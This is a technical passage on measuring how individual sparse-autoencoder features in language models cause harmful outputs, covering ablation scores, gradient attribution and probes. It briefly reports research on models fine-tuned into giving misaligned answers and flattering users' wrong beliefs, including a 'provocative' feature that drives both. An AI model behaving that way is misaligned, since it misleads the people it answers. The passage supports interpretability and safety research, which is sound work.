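Suppose a feature for a rare poison fires on 3 of 100 prompts and scores 0.7 on each of those. It scores 0 on the other 97, so its average over all prompts is 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021. Another feature, for blunt language, fires on all 100 prompts and scores 0.05 on each. The blunt language feature's average is more than twice the poison feature's when all prompts are counted, but the poison feature's average is fourteen times higher when only the prompts where each feature fires are counted.

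In general,

average over all prompts = (share of prompts where the feature fires) × (average where it fires)

The all-prompt average measures how much a feature contributes to harm across the whole set, so it depends on how many poison questions the researcher included. The firing-only average measures how much the feature contributes when it fires. This makes it better for rare but serious harms, but it may use only a few prompts. Cho and colleagues averaged only over tokens where the feature fired, and dropped any feature that fired on fewer than five tokens in their sample of about 524,000.

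Munigety's experiment shows how much the choice of test sentences can matter. It used GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". The SAE had features that fired when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of these cut the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits on sentences about that name and had almost no effect on the others. Across all test sentences, removing the most selective feature lowered the average preference only from 3.71 to 3.60.

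A feature's score also depends on how the prompts are worded. When Munigety rephrased the sentences without changing the task, the features' activations fell by only 10–20%, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. To draw conclusions about harmful requests in general, researchers should therefore average the scores over several phrasings of each request.

### Four output measures

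The choice of M probably matters more than any other, because it determines what counts as a change.

The log-probability of a fixed harmful completion is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

M = Σ_t log p(y_t | prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The zero-out influence score needs no sampling and can detect very small effects, but it only measures the effect on one text. If removing a feature lowers the log-probability of a 50-token answer from −60 to −67, that exact answer becomes about 1,100 times less likely, yet the model may write an equally harmful answer in other words. Longer completions also tend to get larger scores, so researchers often divide the scores by the number of tokens or standardise them, as Guo and colleagues did within each task.

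Logit difference compares a harmful token a with a safe alternative b:

M = logit(a) − logit(b) = log p(a) − log p(b)

The two expressions are equal because the term that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels. A feature that makes both answers more likely by the same factor gets a score of zero. This measure works well when the model expresses its decision in one word, such as "Yes" or "No", and poorly when harm can take many forms.

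Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the removal. If p is the intact distribution and q the ablated one, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

where the sum is over the vocabulary. It fits the definition of the score if M is minus the divergence from the intact distribution, since M is then zero in the intact run. KL divergence detects any change in the output, but it is never negative and doesn't show whether the change made the output more or less harmful.

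Suppose the model could begin its answer to the user's question about heart medicine with one of four words. "Yes" is harmful, "No" is safe, and "Well" and "Okay" could lead to either kind of answer. One feature makes the model answer directly, another makes it cautious, and a third sets the tone.

| Run | Yes | No | Well | Okay | Log-probability score for "Yes" | Logit-difference score | KL divergence |
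|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.02 | – | – | – |
| Without directness | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.665 | 0.035 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Without caution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0 | −1.10 | 0.17 |
| Without tone | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 1.06 |

The directness feature has the highest log-probability score, although it promotes the harmful and safe answers equally. The caution feature scores zero on that measure because removing it lowers the probability of "No" without changing that of "Yes". Only the logit difference shows that it promotes the safe answer over the harmful one. The tone feature has by far the largest KL divergence but no effect on the probability of "Yes" or "No".

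KL divergence also depends on activation size in a different way. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, shows that for a small change to the activation, the divergence is approximately quadratic. For the removal of one feature, this gives

KL ≈ ½ z_j² (d_jᵀ G d_j)

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to changes in h. In 99 tests with small changes, on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the measured divergence was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one. If the approximation holds, doubling a feature's activation quadruples its KL divergence but only doubles its effect on a log-probability, so KL rankings favour strongly active features.

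Some studies use the logit of a single token, which is convenient but harder to interpret because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged. Cho and colleagues removed features that respond to a single word and measured that word's logit. In 31 of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed comparison features. Yet most of these removals barely changed the order of possible next words. For about 98% of the features, the word's rank number, as read out at the same layer, no more than doubled.

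Features in different layers are also harder to compare. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature in the last quarter of the layers lowered its word's final logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing one in the first quarter, but removals in early layers disrupted the layers after them more. A ranking that mixes layers and uses only the final logit will therefore favour late features.

### Counting harmful answers

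The rate of harmful answers is the measure closest to what people care about. Researchers sample many answers with and without the feature, have a judge model grade them, and subtract one rate from the other. This captures harm however it is worded, even if it appears only late in an answer.

A score based on the rate of harmful answers can differ greatly from one based on log-probability. Suppose a feature affects only the first word of a 200-token answer, and removing it lowers the probability of a harmful opening from 0.30 to 0.15. If the opening determines whether the rest of the answer is harmful, the rate of harmful answers halves. The log-probability score is 0.7 nats for the whole completion but only 0.0035 nats per token, which is easy to overlook.

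When a model starts with a strong preference, removing features can weaken that preference without changing the model's answer. In Munigety's test, GPT-2 small preferred the right name by an average of 3.71 logits and chose it in every test sentence. Removing fifteen features at once lowered the average to 3.33, but the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. A model that preferred a harmful answer by a similar margin would keep giving it, so its harmful-answer rate would barely change even if removing a feature clearly changed the logit difference.

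*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to affect. The study therefore used steering instead. A near-zero rate in an ablation test can mean that the feature does nothing, or that it contributes too little by itself to change a decision.

Sampling also adds noise. Suppose researchers grade 240 answers per condition and about 25% of them are harmful. The difference between two rates then has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, even if every answer is independent, so a drop from 25% to 22% after removing a feature could not be distinguished from noise. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 3,750 answers per condition for each feature. Screening thousands of features this way would take too many answers, so the harmful-answer rate is better used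 to check the few that score highest on log-probability or logit difference.

### Two published definitions

GradSAE defines the influence of feature c at token n as

g_(n,c) = p(Y | H) − p(Y | H without feature c at token n)

where H holds the feature activations at all tokens, Y is the answer the model gave, and p stands for the model's logits on that answer. Shu and colleagues then average g over the N tokens of the input. In practice they estimate g from gradients and never run the ablations one by one.

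The calculation removes the feature from one token at a time, rather than from all tokens at once. If either of two tokens is enough to identify the request as being about a poison, removing the feature from one of them has no effect, and the average is zero. Removing it from both might change the answer completely. Dividing by N also makes the score depend on the length of the prompt. A feature that fires once and has an effect of 2 logits gets a score of 0.2 in a 10-token prompt and 0.01 in a 200-token one.

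*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato et al., 2025) uses KL divergence instead. Its method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, blocks a model's access to hazardous knowledge, which requires finding the features that carry that knowledge. The paper defines a feature's influence on a dataset D as the average divergence between the output with the feature at its normal activation and the output with the feature set to zero. The other features and the reconstruction error stay fixed.

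To avoid running the ablations, they assume that the output is a vector Y with Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that feature j shifts its mean by z_j u_j, where u_j is the same in every context. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Averaging this over the dataset gives

Influence_D(j) = (‖u_j‖² / 2σ²) · E_D[z_j²]

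so under these assumptions a feature's influence is proportional to its average squared activation. Real language models don't meet the assumptions exactly. Their outputs are probabilities over tokens, and the effect of a feature usually depends on the context, as the matrix G in Picozzi's formula does.

The formula is most useful for comparing one feature across two datasets, because the factor ‖u_j‖²/2σ² cancels. If a feature's average squared activation is 4 on texts about biological weapons and 0.1 on ordinary texts, its influence is 40 times greater on the former. The factor doesn't cancel between different features, so a feature with a higher average squared activation can have less influence. For example, a feature with an average squared activation of 4 and a factor of 0.01 has an influence of 0.04, less than the 0.1 of a feature with an average squared activation of 1 and a factor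 of 0.1. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge this, but after filtering the features by the ratio between datasets, their method sorts them by squared activation on the hazardous texts, a step the theorem doesn't justify.

They also assume that features are approximately independent, or at least so sparse that their joint effects are negligible. The formula for a single feature doesn't need this, because the other features stay fixed. It becomes necessary when someone adds up the scores of several features. Removing features i and j together has an influence of

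Influence(i) + Influence(j) + (u_i · u_j / σ²) · E_D[z_i z_j]

The last term disappears only if the features never fire together or if they move the output in perpendicular directions. Being uncorrelated isn't enough, because SAE activations are never negative, so E[z_i z_j] is then the product of two positive averages. That product is small only if both features are rarely active. In hazardous texts, which matter most here, features for a pathogen, a laboratory and a weapon will often be active together, so the assumption is weakest there.

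The method still worked well in practice. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that Gemma 2 2B had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 100% to 29.64%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general questions stayed above 99%. The intervention forced the chosen features to large negative values on suspicious inputs rather than setting them to zero, so the result supports the feature selection as a whole but doesn't test the zero-ablation formula.

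### Features that are switched off

If a feature is inactive, z_j is zero and there is nothing to subtract:

S_j = M(h) − M(h − 0 · d_j) = M(h) − M(h) = 0

Zeroing out a feature that doesn't fire on a text has no effect there, whatever the feature's decoder direction and whichever measure the researcher uses. If the rates with and without the feature are estimated from sampled answers, they may differ slightly by chance, but the true difference is still zero.

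The score can't find a safety feature that should have fired on a prompt but didn't, because zeroing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing. Suppose a model has a feature that normally fires on requests to hurt someone and makes the model more careful. If the wording of a prompt keeps that feature below its threshold, the model may give a harmful answer because the feature is inactive. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) estimates that about 99% of features are inactive on any given prompt, and reports that these include safety features that other features suppress.

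A general feature likewise scores zero on any text where a more specific feature has absorbed it.

Finding missing features requires turning them up instead of off, as OpenAI did in its search among weakened features. Recording how often each feature fires next to its score also helps in interpreting zeros. A zero is evidence that a feature has little effect on the chosen measure if the feature fired on every prompt, but it is no evidence either way if the feature never fired.

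### What exact scores cost

For an SAE with 2 million features, scoring every feature on one prompt takes one intact run and 2 million ablated runs. For 100 prompts, the total is about 200 million runs. Inactive features always score zero, so skipping their ablated runs removes most of this work without any loss of accuracy.

The saving depends on how many features fire. Suppose a prompt and its completion total 200 tokens, and 64 features fire on each token, as in the SAE that Wang and colleagues trained for GPT-4o. Then at most 200 × 64 = 12,800 different features can fire on one text, and usually fewer do, because many fire on several tokens. If a run takes a tenth of a second, the computing times are as follows.

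| Features tested | Ablated runs per prompt | Ablated runs for 100 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 2,000,000 | 200 million | 231 days |
| All features that fire anywhere in the text | Up to 12,800 | Up to 1.28 million | Up to 36 hours |
| A shortlist of 1,000 | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 2.8 hours |
| Features that fire on the last prompt token | 64 | 6,400 | 11 minutes |

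Storing the intact run saves more time, because each ablated run can then start from the SAE's layer. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) used this approach on a model trained on cell biology. It ablated 4,065 features in each of 20 cells (about 81,000 runs) in 17.7 hours on one Apple M2 Max chip. Without the stored results, this would have taken about 20 days. Even at the faster speed, 200 million runs would take about five years.

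Sampling answers takes far more compute, because the model needs a separate step for every token it generates. Testing one feature with 240 answers of 200 tokens each takes 48,000 steps, and testing a shortlist of 1,000 features takes 48 million. Researchers scoring a whole dictionary therefore usually estimate the effects from gradients, then run exact ablation only on the features that rank highest.

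## Estimating scores with gradients, and why activation rankings disagree with them

A single backward pass can estimate the zero-out influence score of every feature in a dictionary. This method, called gradient attribution or attribution patching, is accurate for small changes but can be badly wrong for large ones. Its rankings often differ from rankings by activation, because the gradient reflects how later layers use a feature.

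### From removal to a gradient

A backward pass works back from the output through the layers, calculating how much M would change if each internal number changed slightly. Training uses the same calculation, so standard software already includes it. At the SAE's layer, it gives the gradient ∇M, a vector with as many entries as h. The dot product d_j · ∇M is the slope of M along feature j's decoder direction, which is the rate at which M rises as the feature's activation increases.

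For a small step ε against that direction, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

M(h − ε d_j) ≈ M(h) − ε (d_j · ∇M)

Zero-ablation subtracts z_j d_j, so ε is z_j. Substituting this into the definition of the zero-out influence score gives

S_j = M(h) − M(h − z_j d_j) ≈ z_j (d_j · ∇M)

The estimate is therefore the feature's activation times its gradient. If the feature fires on several tokens, the estimate is the sum of this product over those tokens.

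In the heart-medicine example, removing a feature lowered the log-probability of "Yes" by 0.7 nats. Suppose the feature's activation was 3.5 and the slope was 0.18 nats per unit. The estimate is 3.5 × 0.18 = 0.63 nats, slightly below the exact score.

A backward pass takes about twice as long as an ordinary run. If a run takes a tenth of a second, scoring 2 million features on 100 prompts with gradients takes about half a minute, while ablating each feature separately would take 231 days. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE doesn't cause problems because, as Guo and colleagues point out, the encoder only determines how much to subtract, and the gradient comes from the language model's later layers.

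Shu and colleagues tested whether multiplying activation by the slope selects better features than activation alone. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and kept only the reading-comprehension questions that it answered correctly. Zeroing the ten features with the highest average activation lowered the answers' F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 100 to 94.5. Zeroing the ten with the highest gradient attribution lowered it to 60.5. Zeroing only the top feature by gradient attribution lowered it to 82.7, compared with 97.0 for the most active feature. Many strongly active features evidently contribute little to the answer.

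### Plateaus

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero. Suppose M is the probability of a harmful answer and depends on one feature through an S-shaped curve:

M = sigmoid(2z − 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 2z))

At z = 4, the probability is 0.998. Setting z to zero lowers it to 0.119, so the true score is 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at z = 4, with a slope of about 0.005, so the estimate is only 4 × 0.005 = 0.02.

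| Activation z | True zero-out score | Gradient estimate | Integrated gradients, four points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.89 |

As the feature's activation rises from 1 to 4, its true score more than doubles while the gradient estimate falls to a twenty-fifth of its starting value. A gradient ranking can therefore miss a feature on the prompts where it matters most, which are those where the model is nearly certain to give the harmful answer.

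Changing the output measure sometimes helps. The log-probability has the same problem, with a true score of 2.12 nats and an estimate of 0.02. But if "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the logit difference is 2z − 2, which is linear in z, so the estimate of 8 is exact. Using the logit difference removes only the plateau that comes from turning logits into probabilities. The model can have other plateaus, for example when an attention component already gives almost all its weight to one token.

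### Correcting the estimate

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from zero to the feature's actual activation:

S_j = z_j × (average of d_j · ∇M over the path from h − z_j d_j to h)

This is exact, because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. In practice, researchers calculate the gradient at a few points and average them. The last column of the table uses four points, at one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths and seven-eighths of the activation. At z = 4, the slopes are 0.393, 0.393, 0.090 and 0.013. Their average is 0.223, and multiplying it by the activation of 4 gives 0.89.

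Using integrated gradients for one feature at a time makes little sense, since four backward passes take more compute than the single run needed for an exact ablation. Integrated gradients save time only if all the features move along the path together and share the same gradients. The scores then divide the effect of removing all the features together among them, so a feature's share can differ from the effect of removing it alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend integrated gradients for plateaus, although they used the plain estimate in their own experiments.

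A second approach is to take the curvature into account. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a quadratic term, which it finds to be dominant, and a smaller cubic remainder. For zero-ablation, the corrected estimate is

S_j ≈ z_j (d_j · ∇M) − ½ z_j² (d_jᵀ H d_j)

where the matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the gradient itself changes as h changes. Calculating the whole of H would be far too expensive, but the correction only needs its product with d_j, which costs about as much as a few runs. Each feature needs its own product, so this approach suits a shortlist better than a full dictionary.

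The correction also works only if the curvature near h is typical of the whole path. In the plateau example at z = 4, it raises the estimate from 0.02 to 0.10, still far below 0.88. At z = 2, it raises the estimate from 0.42 to 1.06, which is too high.

A third approach is to measure a few effects exactly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the gradient method's error on test prompts. Components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have them on another too, so exact measurements on a small sample can show which estimates need correcting. That experiment replaced the activations of whole components with those from another prompt. The errors may be spread more widely across the features of a large SAE.

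### OpenAI's latent attribution

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used gradients to search for the causes of misaligned answers. Their ranking needed only one model, instead of the two used in the search that found the toxic persona feature. For each prompt, they used a harmful completion C and an acceptable completion C′.

Their score differs from the zero-out score in two ways. They replace a feature's value with its average over a large set of prompts instead of with zero. They also skip the encoder and use the projection h · d_j, which measures how far the whole activation points along the feature's decoder direction. If h̄ is the average activation, the attribution for completion C at one prompt token is

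A_j(C) = ((h − h̄) · d_j) × (d_j · ∇ log p(C))

They average this over all the prompt's tokens, subtract the same average for C′, and average the difference over all pairs. Because h is the same for both completions, the attribution difference at one token simplifies to

A_j(C) − A_j(C′) = ((h − h̄) · d_j) × (d_j · ∇[log p(C) − log p(C′)])

This is a gradient estimate with M = log p(C) − log p(C′), which extends the logit difference from single tokens to whole completions. Unlike a comparison of activations, it can use the prompt's tokens, because the gradients there differ between the two completions. It can therefore find features that were already active when the model started to answer.

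Suppose a feature's projection on a token is 3 and its average projection is 1. Increasing the projection by one unit would raise the log-probability of the harmful completion by 0.20 and that of the acceptable one by 0.05. The attribution difference is (3 − 1) × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.30.

A feature below its average can also score highly. If the projection is 0, the average is 1, and one more unit would lower the log-probability of the harmful completion relative to the acceptable one by 0.25, the attribution difference is (0 − 1) × (−0.25) = 0.25. The harmful completion was more likely because a protective feature was weaker than average. Zero-ablation would miss this because the projection is already 0.

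The drawback of projections is that features with overlapping directions affect one another's scores. In the earlier example with three features, the cooking feature was inactive on the token "dose", but the activation's projection onto the cooking feature's direction was −3.56 because of the medicine and poisoning features. A projection-based score could therefore be nonzero for the cooking feature, even though zeroing it would have no effect on that token.

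Dupre la Tour and Mossing first applied the method to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of completions. From an SAE with about 2 million features, they selected the 100 with the largest attribution difference. Many of these had decoder directions close to those of tokens such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "hacker". For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one.

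They then steered with every feature on both lists, subtracting its direction in the misaligned model and adding it in the aligned one, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. More features from the attribution list than from the other list changed the models' behaviour, in both directions, and the average change was larger. A second experiment, with the 148 pairs from the model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, gave the same result.

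The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both experiments. It also steered the model toward each behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Tokens related to its direction include "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil", and steering with it made the answers aggressive and incendiary. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature and were surprised that one feature could drive two behaviours that seem so different.

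These results are good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist, though the comparison was not entirely even. The attribution ranking used completions already labelled as harmful or acceptable, while the activation ranking compared two models, so some of attribution's advantage may come from the labels. Also, steering tests whether a feature can produce a behaviour, and the provocative feature could do so without having caused most of the original harmful completions. Subtracting features from the misaligned model comes closer to testing what caused them.

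Ranking features by gradient alone identifies those that could make a completion more likely, including inactive ones. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's activation, or by the activation's difference from its average, identifies features that did contribute to the completion. For this reason, Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise using completions that the model wrote itself.

### What activations leave open

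Guo and colleagues proved in October 2026 that natural activations and outputs don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Activation rankings can therefore disagree with the effects of removal no matter how much data researchers collect.

Suppose a feature's activation z is 1 on every prompt in a sample. One model's output is M = x, where x stands for everything else the model computes, and another's is M = x + 5(z − 1). Since z − 1 is zero on every prompt, the two models give identical outputs, and any statistic calculated from their activations and outputs is the same for both. But removing the feature, by setting z to 0, has no effect in the first model and lowers M by 5 in the second.

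The proof extends this to any direction in which the sampled activations don't vary. Adding a term that depends only on such a direction leaves every observed output unchanged but can give an intervention any effect, including one with the opposite sign. This applies to correlations, differences of means, statistical tests and linear probes.

Such directions were common in the study's data. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The activations in a group could therefore vary in at most ten dimensions, although each token's activation has hundreds or thousands of numbers. When a feature's decoder direction was added at the last token, a median of more than 99.9% of the change lay outside those dimensions.

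Larger groups would cover more directions. The theorem shows only that activation rankings can't guarantee an effect by themselves, not that they are usually wrong. Researchers who have the model's weights can estimate the effect with gradients or measure it by intervening directly.

### Three sources of disagreement

Guo and colleagues also worked out why a linear probe and a gradient give different predictions. Their probe predicts the log-probability of an answer from one feature's score at the last token. Multiplying the probe's slope by the average change in that score gives the effect that the probe predicts for an intervention. The gap between this and the average gradient estimate has exactly three terms:

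probe prediction − gradient estimate = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits a straight line across prompts, whereas a gradient measures the slope at each prompt. Suppose one prompt has z = 0 and another has z = 4 on the S-shaped curve above. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.22, but the local slopes are 0.21 and 0.005, which average 0.11. The probe correctly predicts that removing the feature lowers M by 0.44 on average, while the gradient predicts 0.01. A gap between the two therefore doesn't prove that the probe is wrong, so both predictions need checking against real interventions.

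The omitted-variable term arises when features occur together. Suppose a feature for medicine names and a feature for intent to harm always fire equally strongly, and only intent affects the answer. A probe on the medicine feature will still predict the answer perfectly, even though removing that feature wouldn't change the answer. The same problem arises when removing a feature changes tokens that the probe doesn't read.

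The edit–gradient covariance appears when a feature tends to fire on prompts where the model is unusually sensitive to it. Suppose a feature has activation 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, with a slope of 0.5 where it fires and −0.5 elsewhere. The average activation is 2 and the average slope is 0, so multiplying the averages gives a score of 0. Multiplying activation by slope on each prompt before averaging gives the correct estimate of 1. The covariance is zero for steering that adds the same amount on every prompt, but it can be large for ablation. In the experiments, it was larger than the product of the averages for 17% to 52% of feature–task pairs, depending on the model.

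### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with an SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks covered antonyms, last letters, patterns within a prompt, simple arithmetic, and facts such as capitals and birthplaces. None involved harmful behaviour. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others for the tests.

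The candidate features came from FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much they help predict the output. In the earlier example about Turkey, removing the feature that FDFI ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Removing the first-ranked feature raised it only to 0.353, although this removal changed the activations four times as much. The gradient estimates were close to the measured effects of both removals.

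The researchers compared the predictions with about 43,000 real single-feature ablations across the four models. They measured effects in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within each task.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe | Correlation with true effect, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 | 0.94 |
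| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 | 0.97 |

The sign figures cover only ablations that had an effect. The probe predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive at the last token, and the researchers counted that as a wrong sign, so its low figures don't mean that its predictions usually pointed the wrong way. Predicting no change is still a failure if the feature acts through earlier tokens. The gradient's lead in average error is large in GPT-2 and Llama but smaller in the two Gemma models, where its estimates also correlated only moderately with the true effects.

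The gradient did best in a steering test, where it predicted the sign of the effect correctly for all 380 feature-task combinations and the size almost exactly. The probe overstated the effect by a factor of about 130 to 400 for these features, which were chosen because their probe slopes were largest. But the steering steps were tiny, typically changing the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. A gradient should predict such small changes almost perfectly, so the test mostly shows how inaccurate the probe was.

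The gradient estimate becomes less accurate at larger steps. When the researchers steered by a feature's maximum activation, the effect per unit differed from the estimate by more than half for 4% to 24% of the combinations FDFI had selected. At five times the maximum, that share was 65% to 74%. The gradient correctly identified the feature with the strongest steering effect in all 28 combinations of model and task at a step of one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random guessing would get about 3 right.

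Zeroing a feature never changes its activation on a token by more than its current value, so single-feature ablation mostly stays within the range where the estimate worked well. Clamping features at five to twenty times their highest value, as in the Claude 3 Sonnet experiments, goes far outside that range, so a gradient score is a poor guide to how a model will respond to strong steering.

The last test compared methods for selecting features. Each method chose up to ten features per task, and the researchers zeroed them together on prompts that the gradient method had not used for selection. The gradient method's features had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had a larger effect than those chosen by difference of means in 24 combinations, although the two methods were practically tied on average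 in Gemma 2 2B. They had a larger effect than FDFI's features in 23, but that advantage could be due to the choice of tasks.

A larger effect in this test could be a larger increase or a larger decrease in the probability of the correct answer. Each task also has only one correct answer, so the log-probability of that answer is a natural measure. Harmful answers can take many forms, so the same estimates may be less accurate at predicting changes in the rate of harmful answers.

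### Features a probe reads and features that drive the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a test closer to harmful behaviour. They showed the chat version of Gemma 2 9B true and false factual statements and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", for each. An existing linear probe distinguished the true statements from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers wanted to know whether the SAE features behind the probe also determined the model's answers.

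One ranking ordered features by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's direction. The other used the average size of the gradient of the logit difference between "True" and "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings, and 12 of the top 100. This overlap is far more than chance would give, but it still means the probe and the model's answer depend on largely different features.

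The researchers then removed sets of 16 features at the last prompt token. One set contained features near the top of both rankings. Another came from a learned mask, which selects features that best reproduce the probe's output when weighted by their activations.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, using activations | 17.6% | 39.9% |
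| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's output more than three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped only half as many answers. A probe can evidently read information from features that have little influence on the answer.

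Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the gradient without multiplying it by the activation, so their poor result doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues. An inactive feature can have the largest gradient, but zeroing it does nothing. Tiwari and colleagues also ignored the gradient's sign, so their set could include features that push the answer in opposite directions, whose effects cancel out when they are removed together. The study shows that the gradient alone is a poor guide to ablation, but it didn't test gradient attribution.

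A flipped answer also doesn't mean that the model became honest. In a check on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features supported the answer "True" whether or not it was correct, so removing them made "False" more likely.

### Swapped and zeroed activations

Researchers often validate gradient methods by swapping activations between prompts rather than zeroing them. For example, they may run a model on a sentence with a singular subject and replace some of its activations with those from the same sentence with a plural subject. The estimated effect is then the gradient times the difference between the two activations, whereas for zero-ablation it is the gradient times the whole activation.

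In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on both kinds of intervention. They ranked a model's components, left the top k unchanged, swapped or zeroed the rest, and checked whether the model still preferred the original answer. Their compactness score averages the results over many values of k and gives small values heavy weight, so a high score means that a few components are enough to preserve the answer.

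On SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, integrated gradients did better than the plain estimate when the other activations were swapped. Compactness averaged 0.65 with integrated gradients and 0.58 with the plain estimate on four grammar tasks, and 0.50 and 0.33 on four arithmetic tasks. Correcting for curvature along the path therefore mattered more in arithmetic.

Gradient methods that had done well with swapped activations did much worse under zero-ablation. One was expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that uses random points along the path. AttnLRP, which changes how the backward pass handles attention and other nonlinear parts of the model, did much better.

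Arora and colleagues had good results in both settings with their own method, which learns the ranking instead of calculating it from a formula. At each training step, it picks a random k, mostly preserves the k components with the highest scores, and adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer. On SAE features, it used 5,000 backward passes per task, as many as the plain estimate and integrated gradients.

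The difference is probably due to the size of the change. Swapping activations between two similar prompts leaves most of the model's state intact, while zeroing everything outside the top k removes almost all of it, so the slope near the original state is a poor guide to the result. Zeroing a single feature is a much smaller change, and the ablations by Guo and colleagues suggest that gradients usually predict the direction of its effect correctly. Still, good results with swapped activations don't guarantee good zero-out estimates, so researchers should compare some estimates with exact zero-ablations on their own prompts. They should include active features with low estimates, because a feature on a plateau would have a low estimate even if zeroing it had a large effect.

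## Choosing the replacement value and checking for off-distribution activations

Zeroing is one way to remove a feature, and other replacement values can give the same feature a different score. Any replacement can produce an off-distribution activation, which is a vector that the model never produces on natural text. The score may then measure how the model responds to this unusual vector instead of the feature's normal contribution.

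### Zero as a resting value

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value for a neuron or an attention head. A head may add roughly the same vector to the residual stream on every text, and the later layers will have adapted to that vector during training. Zeroing the head removes this constant part along with the part that depends on the text. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warned in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that zero-ablation can take a model far outside its usual range of activations. Li and Subramani (2026) see no reason in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* to treat zero as a neutral state for a component.

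Zero is a meaningful replacement value for an SAE feature because the feature is zero most of the time. Zeroing it therefore usually puts it in a state that is very common in the input to later layers. The decoder's offset b and the contributions of the other features stay unchanged. This is the main argument for using zero as the default with SAEs, and it is a good one for most features.

### When zeroing a feature is unnatural

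The argument fails for features that are active almost everywhere. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) sorts such features into six kinds. Some track a token's position in the sentence, paragraph or context, some track the subject of the current passage, and some track the part of speech. Others promote tokens with a particular first letter or follow the main directions in which activations vary. The sixth kind regulates how evenly the model spreads its probabilities and has little effect on which token comes next. Removing one of these could produce a large KL divergence without making the output any more or less harmful.

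Suppose a feature's activation is between 8 and 12 on every token, with an average of 10, and each unit adds 0.1 nats to the log-probability of a harmful answer. Zeroing the feature gives an average score of 1.0, which would put it near the top of most rankings. But natural texts never move the feature more than 2 units from its average, so it explains at most 0.2 nats of the difference between a given text and an average one. The score is also 1.0 only if the slope stays the same down to zero, a value the feature never takes on natural text.

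A few such features can dominate a ranking. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) excluded the 2.3% of GPT-2's active features most closely tied to massive activations, a few extremely large values inside the model. The average zero-ablation effect of the top 50 features then fell from 0.097 to 0.013 nats per prediction. In Gemma 2 9B, it fell only from 0.018 to 0.015.

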